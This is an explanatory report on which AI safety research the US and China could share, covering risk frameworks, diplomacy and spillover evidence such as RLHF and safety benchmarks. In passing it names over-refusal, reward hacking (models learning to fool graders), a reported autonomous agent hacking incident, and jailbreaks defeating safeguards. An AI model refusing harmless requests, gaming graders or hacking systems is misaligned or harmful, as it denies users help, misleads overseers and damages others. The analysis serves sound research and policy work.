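# Which technical AI safety research can rival states openly share?

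## What would rival states be sharing, and why is it disputed?

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause harm. Universities, companies and government institutes in many countries do this work and publish much of it. The United States and China, which build the most capable AI systems, treat AI as part of a contest for economic and military power. Each has reason to want the other's systems to be safe, because an accident or a stolen tool can do damage across a border, but also has reason not to help the other build stronger systems.

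Suppose an American laboratory develops a better test of whether an AI model can break into computer networks without human help, one that detects this ability in some models where older tests missed it. The laboratory wants to publish the test, and officials in Washington ask whether Chinese developers should have it too. A Chinese company could use it to find the ability before releasing a model and restrict it, which would protect American hospitals and banks as well as Chinese ones. But a developer could also use the test to measure progress in hacking and train a model to be a better attacker. The test tasks might expose weaknesses in real networks, and the Chinese company could use the time it saved on failed releases to catch up with American developers. Chinese officials would face the same question if a Chinese laboratory developed such a test.

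The danger in the example is realistic. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents from the American company OpenAI, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models.

### What a laboratory could hand over

Much depends on what the states share. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. A state that shares a model's weights lets its rival run the model with all its capabilities, alter it, and try to train away its safety restrictions.

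Some developers do this voluntarily, for everyone. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, without governments having to negotiate a transfer, and Chinese companies have released many. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 how the company had defended itself against an attack in July. The staff first tried closed American models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. They then fought off the attack with an open model from China, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

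Safety research can travel without any weights. Four kinds of it matter most here.

Alignment techniques are methods for making a system pursue the goals and follow the rules its developers intend. If the laboratory in the example had found a way to train a model to refuse to attack networks even when a user disguises the request, that would be one. A rival could use the same method on its own models, and might find that it also makes them better at following instructions in general, and so better products.

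Evaluation is testing a system to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. The hacking test is an evaluation, and its parts can be shared separately: the general method, the software that runs the test, the tasks, and the scores of particular models. A government could release the method and withhold the tasks and scores.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. If an evaluation showed that a model broke into a network, interpretability researchers would look for the internal activity that produced the attack, perhaps to detect that activity early or switch it off.

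Verification covers methods by which one party can check another's claims about its AI systems or computing. It is easy to confuse with evaluation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses training data to illustrate the difference. Finding out what data a model was trained on is evaluation, while confirming or refuting a developer's claim that the model was trained on a particular dataset is verification. Because verification starts from a claim the developer has already made, in principle it need not reveal anything more.

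### Three forms of sharing

The laboratory and its government also have to choose how to share the result with the rival. Open publication releases it to everyone, including allies, rivals and criminals, and nobody can take it back. Closed exchange passes it to a named counterpart, who might not keep it private. In joint work, both sides produce the result together, which brings their researchers, and sometimes their equipment, into contact.

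During the Cold War, in the early 1960s, the United States privately gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this exchange to both governments seeing a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and to the early devices being simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. The second condition is harder to meet in AI, because the safety method and the system it makes safe are often parts of the same training process.

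Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of cooperation by the relation between the parties, rather than by the route the result takes. In coordination, several parties acknowledge a common view, or agree on aims and then pursue them separately and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but set up no common effort to act on it. In collaboration, the parties pursue a shared goal jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise.

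Joint work is collaboration by definition, but states can coordinate extensively without sharing any research. For example, two presidents can promise to keep humans in control of a weapon without their scientists exchanging any files. A headline about "AI cooperation" between the United States and China may therefore have nothing to do with the laboratory's test.

### Why governments hesitate

People who favour sharing begin with harms that no country can prevent alone. For example, the effects of a system that copies or improves itself without human approval would not stay within one country. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a technique that reliably lowered that risk could be worth giving to a rival, provided it lowered the risk overall and revealed no sensitive commercial or security information. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that an alert system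 for AI incidents would rest on shared vulnerabilities and would not require the two countries to establish strategic trust first.

People who want to withhold the research worry that cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than their own country, expose secrets, or give saboteurs a way in. Current tensions intensify all of these worries. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models by harvesting their output, a practice known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Four days later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, published an essay that called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also described a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Anyone who believes that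 must see it as a drawback if a safety method speeds up a Chinese developer, even if the method also prevents an accident.

But Amodei also supports some cooperation. Later that month he asked the Security Council for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems for verifying them and a global alert system. The two positions are compatible if only some research is safe to share.

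China is suspicious for a different reason. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China regards an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. Beijing says it takes safety seriously, but it objects to measures that could keep it from catching up. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026, warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become a way to deny technology to others. On this view, an American offer to share safety research may come with a request to slow down. A proposal therefore has to address both concerns about leaks and concerns that it would hold some states back.

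### What researchers already share

Researchers already work together, though their governments have not settled this question. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than those of any other pair of countries. The pattern extends to safety, where China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has held that place since.

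Most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author, so China has the largest share of a fairly small group of papers. The figures count a paper with authors from several foreign countries once for each country. They also leave out 2023 and 2024, because the data for those years were incomplete. AI first became a topic at a meeting between an American and a Chinese president in 2023, so the figures cannot show whether joint work declined after leaders took up the subject. They also cover only joint work that led to a published paper, which excludes companies' private contacts.

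National guidance may require individual academics to assess whether others could misuse their work, look into a partner's military links, and consult sanctions and export-control lists. Bucknall and colleagues see a gap in these checks because few of them consider the particular features of a technology. For example, a professor can use a list to find out whether a partner's university is under sanctions, but not whether an interpretability result is more dangerous to share than a verification protocol.

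Industry also has a history of exchange. Microsoft founded a research laboratory in China, Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI capabilities. Institutions spanning the two countries have long produced results like this, which are far more useful to a competitor than most safety papers.

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the British-led International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. The report aimed to establish a common understanding of existing research, which is easier for rivals to do together than running new experiments.

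### What governments have agreed

Official contact between Washington and Beijing is much more limited. AI reached the leaders' agenda in 2023, and the two governments held a dedicated dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was coordination in the sense used above, because each side made a commitment about its own forces.

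The two countries returned to the subject in 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The two leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) nonetheless credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the ministry's fuller wording, which describes it as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The claim is therefore consistent with the Geneva talks two years earlier.

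Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. The official Chinese list of results, published in People's Daily Online as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a communication channel for AI incidents and a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. Research sharing is not on the list. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, although some experts thought the working-level steps were important. On the morning of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, beside Trump, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

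On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to the responsible department, the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

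A speech by Bessent in New York on 10 November was the closest either government came to promising an exchange of safety research. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Such an exchange would directly concern the laboratory's test. But this was one side's expectation, and "best practices" could mean anything from a general checklist to the test tasks themselves.

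Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said a major achievement of the trip was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work in practice. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

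In early December, it was still unclear whether the exchange promised for November had taken place. In the account of Shenzhen that AsiaOne reported, Bessent mentioned neither a session of the AI Dialogue nor any agreement to share research. The incident channel has been agreed on, but its working rules are not public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

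## Which tests have been proposed?

If American and Chinese officials do exchange "best practices" for evaluating AI models, as Bessent expects, somebody will have to decide which methods, tasks and results to hand over. Researchers have proposed various criteria for such decisions, and most of them come down to three questions about a piece of research:

- Capability spillover: would it help anyone build more capable AI systems, as well as safer ones?
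- Shared interest: would it help prevent a harm that both countries would suffer?
- Relative power: would the rival gain more from it than the country that shares it?

The easiest research to share gets a no, a yes and a no.

The questions about spillover and relative power can have different answers. Suppose a safety method also makes training cheaper. If neither the United States nor China had it before, sharing it speeds up both, and the balance between them may stay the same. If American laboratories have already used it for a year, sharing it doesn't speed up work on the world's most advanced models but helps Chinese laboratories catch up. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American think tank RAND, argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

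Officials as well as researchers appeal to shared interest. Before the New York talks in September 2026, Bessent said the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. The same statement began by calling the United States the leader in AI, so Bessent had relative power in mind too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the very broad argument that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Wang, of Tsinghua University, expects the most fruitful talks to be about the social problems AI creates and the use of AI against crime and terrorism.

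Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on aviation safety. The contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The paper defines "areas of mutual interest" as research and information on which developers can collaborate with minimal downside risks, excluding sensitive intellectual property. A year earlier, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had defined them as things developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The newer definition is weaker, because even a useless dataset could meet it. Anyone applying it must still ask what harm the research would prevent and who would suffer that harm.

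### An earlier question about publication

Researchers asked how widely anyone should share alignment work, given its side effects, before they asked what rival states could share. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) was written for governments, foundations and international organisations that might fund such work. It recommends that public institutions favour work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to pay for alignment work that makes their systems more useful.

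Some findings reduce risk but could also speed up dangerous capabilities. Guest and colleagues suggested that decision-makers consider sharing these only with people who work directly on safeguards for powerful systems, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. They added that this would often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes a finding harder for others to check and build on. Restricted sharing is also difficult between rival states, because the people who would put a safeguard into a Chinese model often work for the company building the model. An American laboratory could hardly inform them without informing the company.

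Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, considered track II meetings between the United States and China, which are unofficial dialogues between private citizens, often experts. They looked for topics that participants could discuss without causing either of two problems. The first is proliferation, by which they mean spreading knowledge of how to build AI with stronger offensive or dual-use capabilities (those that serve both civilian and military ends, or both good and harmful ones). The second is unintentionally disclosing how capable a country's AI systems already are. For example, if a participant mentions that a developer has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, others may conclude that the models are close to having it.

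### Four risks

A year later, Bucknall and colleagues published the fullest framework so far. It consists of four risks a state takes when it cooperates with a rival on AI safety.

The research might advance the global frontier, that is, make the world's best AI systems more capable. Bucknall and colleagues cite the 2023 work on side effects for this risk. A state that wanted to be the only one to benefit from such an advance would object to sharing it. A cautious state might decide not to do the research at all, even alone.

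The work might also advance the rival in particular. A state that leads in AI could lose part of its lead if the rival applies the results or gains access to knowledge and equipment that the leader provided for the project.

Cooperation might expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to it, so a joint study could reveal its weak points to the rival. The early permissive action links were simple enough to avoid this danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American attempts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust.

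Finally, cooperation might give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. The partner could hide a back door in jointly built software, or misuse computing equipment it received for the project.

The risk of advancing the frontier corresponds to the spillover test, and the risk of advancing the rival corresponds to the relative-power test. Exposure and sabotage also affect relative power, since a state that knows the weak points of its rival's power grid has an advantage over it. But neither requires a gain in AI capability, so an official who thought of relative power only as a race to build better models would miss both. The risk of sabotage also depends on how the states share, because a paper that anyone can read gives a partner nothing to tamper with.

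None of the four risks corresponds to shared interest, and a state could avoid all four by sharing nothing. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not set out to investigate the specific benefits of cooperation, and they do not claim that their list of risks is complete. They use their framework to rank areas of research by how dangerous an exchange would be, but it cannot show whether any exchange is worthwhile.

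Some dangers don't fit well into either set. Guest and Williams worried about disclosing how good a country's AI already is. This has no obvious place among the four risks, because Bucknall and colleagues tie the exposure risk to strategic technologies other than AI. RAND also suggests that a rival with safer AI might use it in more dangerous ways, much as a driver with good brakes might drive faster. That could make the world less safe even if the research added nothing to AI capabilities.

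### When the tests disagree

Suppose an American laboratory discovers how to remove knowledge of how to make pathogens from an open-weight model so thoroughly that nobody can train it back in. Bengio and colleagues list such methods among their research priorities and describe managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. This method would pass the spillover test because it only removes knowledge from a model. It would also pass the shared-interest test because an epidemic started by terrorists could reach both countries.

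Now suppose that several governments have barred Chinese open-weight models from public contracts because of this danger. The method would then fail the relative-power test. Chinese companies could use it to win those contracts, while American companies that sell access to closed models would lose customers and gain little, since they can already block dangerous requests on their own servers.

If failing any one test rules out sharing, the laboratory keeps the method to itself. Officials who instead weigh the test results together would compare the lost contracts with the chance of an epidemic, and they would have a strong case for sharing the method.

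Published proposals include both vetoes on risky topics and tests that weigh risks against benefits. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese documents and excludes topics that would be too sensitive, which amounts to a veto. Guest and Williams also screened out risky topics, but left open how heavily to weigh risks against benefits. They concede that many technical safety insights probably contribute at least somewhat to proliferation. A strict veto would therefore block a lot of useful work because of small side effects, unless it ignored spillover below some threshold.

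In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, came closer to weighing factors against each other. Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5, once for the chance that official talks would make progress and once for the topic's value in reducing serious risks. Kimmel then combined the two ratings, so a high one could make up for a low one. Threats from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had one of the highest combined ratings.

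The seven former American officials in the group saw a better than even chance of productive talks on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Even so, political feasibility seems to need a separate question, because these officials broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable but expected most of the talks to fail.

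Weighing is difficult in practice because nobody has good estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much a given method would reduce the chance. The harm from helping a competitor is often easier to picture, so officials may give it too much weight. A veto doesn't require these estimates and is easier to apply. It makes most sense for things that almost no benefit could justify handing over, such as a working cyberweapon or a map of the weak points in a power grid. Officials will have to weigh benefits against harms in the many other cases, where research fails a test only slightly.

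### Who has to prove the case

When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on whether the person who wants to share must show that it is safe or the person who wants to withhold must show that it is dangerous. American scientists faced this problem during the Cold War, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American research. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a panel recommended that the government leave university research entirely unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all of four criteria:

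- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly countries that could also supply it have equally secure controls.

The four criteria put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a restriction, since research would stay open unless all four were established. The panel had found a strong consensus that universities and open science accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. Even in the small "gray area" where all four criteria applied but secrecy was unwarranted, the panel proposed giving the government 60 days to seek changes to a manuscript and leaving the final decision to publish with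 the university.

Much AI safety research would easily meet the criterion of rapid development, and a good deal of it is dual-use. Under the panel's rule, people would then argue about whether the research has near-term military benefit and whether the rival could get the same thing elsewhere. Neither the three tests nor the four risks include a separate question about other sources, although the answer matters a great deal, because withholding a method that Chinese researchers will publish next month protects very little.

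RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same secrets sooner or later, but suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and talk instead about matters such as incident reporting and risk management. Under this approach, anyone who wants to share technical work has to justify doing so.

The two positions are closer than they look because they start from different situations. The 1982 panel was defending professors who routinely published their work. Many of the most advanced AI methods belong to companies that keep them private, and a government that lets a professor publish is doing much less than one that asks a company to brief a competitor. It seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before sharing a secret than before leaving published work alone, particularly since nobody can take a secret back. But delay can also do harm if an accident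 happens before the method is shared. In a closed exchange or joint project, Beijing will also apply its own tests, so American approval alone is not enough.

### What exactly to judge

All of these tests give clearer results for a particular method, dataset, finding or tool than for a whole field. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, treat infrastructure for safety research as one area, so a single verdict would have to cover both shared computing clusters and software for running evaluations. A partner could use a cluster to train a harmful system, but Inspect, the evaluation software from Britain's AI Safety Institute, probably reveals nothing sensitive about national infrastructure.

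Judging each item separately takes a lot of work and can produce lists too long to use. The National Academies panel complained that the American list of militarily critical technologies had grown to about 700 pages and was useless as a guide to controlling scientific communication. Officials can still sort items by field first, to decide which need close review and which need only a quick check.

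The panel was especially concerned about the "know-how" that foreign researchers gain from long participation in American projects. A Chinese engineer who spent a year helping to build a harmless evaluation tool could learn how an American laboratory trains and runs its models, even if nobody shared documents describing it. Officials considering such a joint project would have to assess the tool, who would work on it and for how long, and what else those people would see.

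## Does safety research also make AI more capable?

To judge research item by item, officials first have to find out how much each safety method would add to AI capability. Bucknall and colleagues call such side effects "capability externalities". They can arise in at least four ways, and several may apply to the same method.

### Four routes from safety to capability

Safety research most directly makes AI more capable when the safety technique itself improves performance. Training a model to do exactly what the user asked will prevent some harmful behaviour, but it will also help the model write better code and summaries.

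Developers can use a test as a training target. They could use the hacking test in the earlier example this way, and also elicitation, the methods for drawing out a model's best performance. Something similar happened to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Researchers created it for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers can raise a model's score by making it better at science, and GPQA is now a standard measure of capability.

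An insight from safety research can also inspire better designs later. According to RAND, interpretability discoveries have in a few cases led to more efficient model architectures that were no safer than the old ones.

Improving a system's reliability can make it usable where it wasn't before. Suppose a bank tests a model for answering customers' questions and rejects it because one answer in ten contains made-up figures. If safety researchers cut the rate to one in a thousand, the bank might use the model, even though they added no knowledge to it.

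The online essay *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", the time until very powerful AI arrives. For example, someone could question a truthful AI system to help them build an unsafe one. The essay may be right about the direction of the effect, but a decision about sharing research also depends on how large the effect is.

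### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which both improves performance directly and makes models more reliable. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages. At that stage it can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. If a user types a question, it may respond with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them.

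Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's model GPT-3 further in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
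3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts from customers, and the reward model scored the answers. A learning algorithm then adjusted the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The researchers called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to that GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

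But RLHF also lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the third step. Much of the gain in usefulness seems to have come from making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. For example, GPT-3 could already answer questions about code but needed more careful prompting.

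People disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI development. OpenAI used it to train the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. In the online debate *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that the chatbot had attracted about $10 billion in extra AI investment. A researcher who had worked on RLHF replied that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Another participant thought people were mainly excited by a free and convenient chat interface.

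The two sides came closer to agreeing once they compared the $10 billion with total investment. The critic put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes ChatGPT's contribution 2% to 5%. The RLHF researcher accepted that range and guessed that this contribution might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two. Counting all of ChatGPT's effects, the researcher estimated that development would have been one to four weeks slower if OpenAI had never released it.

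These are guesses, and better evidence was hard to find. OpenAI had trained one earlier model on answers that people rated highly and its successor with RLHF, but comparing them did not settle how much RLHF added. The participants disagreed about how much better the successor was, and some pointed out that OpenAI might have trained the two models on different underlying data.

The participants also argued over whether RLHF mattered if other developers would have invented it anyway. The RLHF researcher answered that doing things sooner matters, which is also true when a state gives a method to a rival. RLHF is no longer worth withholding because it is already public. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, still presents imitation followed by RLHF as the way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The difficult decisions will be about newer methods that laboratories haven't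 published.

### Comparing many models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests that give a score) measure anything other than general ability. The researchers took 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models and gave each model a single capability score.

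Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. They treated values below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was about 0.68. In the results selected below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

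| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
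| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks, prompts that get round safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to general capability. A company could therefore build a bigger model, see its truthfulness score rise, and advertise this as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on biological weapons risk, however, because they knew more that could help someone make such a weapon.

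Those models are old now, but a larger study partly confirms the result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, eight of which were dropped from the main analysis. Some kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. For example, the accuracy score of BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

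Resistance to attack seems to depend much less on capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. The institute attributes the differences mostly to the effort developers put into their defences. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get round one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

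*PropensityBench* (2025), which tested whether models tend to take harmful actions, likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements would predict. These results are encouraging for sharing safety research because they suggest developers can make models much safer without waiting for better ones.

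However, correlations based on a few models can be badly wrong. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation between models' ability to recognise harmless records and their scores on a general knowledge test was 0.85 across the first nine models, but 0.16 across twenty.

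### Measuring one technique

Even a reliable correlation between capability and safety scores can't show how much capability a rival would gain from a particular technique. Expensive cars tend to have both powerful engines and good airbags, but fitting an airbag doesn't make the engine more powerful. Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether making a model more capable raises its safety score, whereas an official deciding what to share needs to know whether adding a safety technique raises a model's capability.

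A low correlation between capability and safety can be just as misleading. More capable models aren't better at resisting jailbreaks, but a particular method of resisting them could still make training cheaper. Sharing that method would help a rival build stronger models despite the low correlation.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them will be right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. The score may work well for comparing two calibration techniques on the same model. But across different language models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, so it mostly measured capability.

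*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Higher scores on a general knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. The correlation nearly disappeared, falling to −0.03, once the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages.

A better experiment measures a model, applies the safety technique to it and measures it again. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the effect of safety training on reasoning in this way:

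change in reasoning = reasoning score after safety training − reasoning score before it

Some safety techniques make a model less capable, the opposite of what a government worried about spillover would expect. This loss is called a "safety tax". *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training two reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them safer but lowered each model's reasoning accuracy by about 15 points. Bengio and colleagues note that unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, also sacrifices some beneficial uses of that knowledge.

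How sharing safety research affects a rival's capabilities also depends on what the rival would do otherwise. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several ways researchers have found to reduce the safety tax, such as leaving unchanged the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. Suppose a new method lowers the tax from 15 points to 3. A rival that had skipped safety training would lose 3 points by adopting it, but a rival already using the old method would gain 12 and might release a noticeably better product.

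Sometimes nobody can separate the safety technique from the capability technique. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a training programme that first improved a model's general abilities and then trained it for safety and capability together, with the aim of improving both. The choice to label work as safety or capability can also be arbitrary. AI developers often use one model to grade another's work during training, and a model that learns to fool the grader can learn to cheat. Making graders harder to fool can therefore improve safety, but a participant in the 2026 online discussion *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* counts it as ordinary capabilities work.

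Comparing a model before and after training is also little help in assessing the slower routes. It can't detect a better design that someone thinks of two years later, and a benchmark score doesn't show whether a bank will now start using the model.

### Ten techniques at 25 to 2

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the methods the two countries exchange should add much more to safety than to capability. If a technique made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Sheehan writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wants the two countries to make AI safer in parallel, each out of self-interest, while exchanging some methods for finding and containing dangerous capabilities.

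Suppose that "25 percent safer" means a quarter less risk, that a rival adopts ten such techniques, and that their effects multiply:

- Risk falls to 0.75^10 ≈ 0.056 of its original level, a cut of about 94%.
- Capability rises to 1.02^10 ≈ 1.22 times its original level, a gain of about 22%.

Failures may do more damage when systems are more capable, but this would cancel the benefit only if each 2% gain in capability made the expected damage a third larger, since 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. With these numbers, the case for sharing is very strong where the main concern is accidents, though the 22% could still matter to a state worried about which side gains more.

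The result is sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If each technique actually reduced risk by 10% and raised capability by 10%, ten of them would cut risk by only 65% and multiply capability by 2.6. Measurements of safety and capability vary so much that an official could easily make errors of this size.

The calculation also assumes that each technique removes a quarter of the risk that the others leave. Ten techniques that all block the same attacks would reduce risk by 25% in total, while capability might still rise by 22%, although capability gains can overlap too. A developer can also undo a safety gain with later training. *Mitigating Safety Tax* summarises research which found that training a model on worked examples of reasoning can severely damage its safety.

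A bigger difficulty is that "25 percent safer" has no agreed unit. It could mean a quarter fewer insulting replies or a quarter lower chance of an engineered epidemic. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models differently. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so improving a model on one measure can make it worse on another. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher main score than five of the 21 models with usable results on the benchmark of agent records that Wang and colleagues examined.

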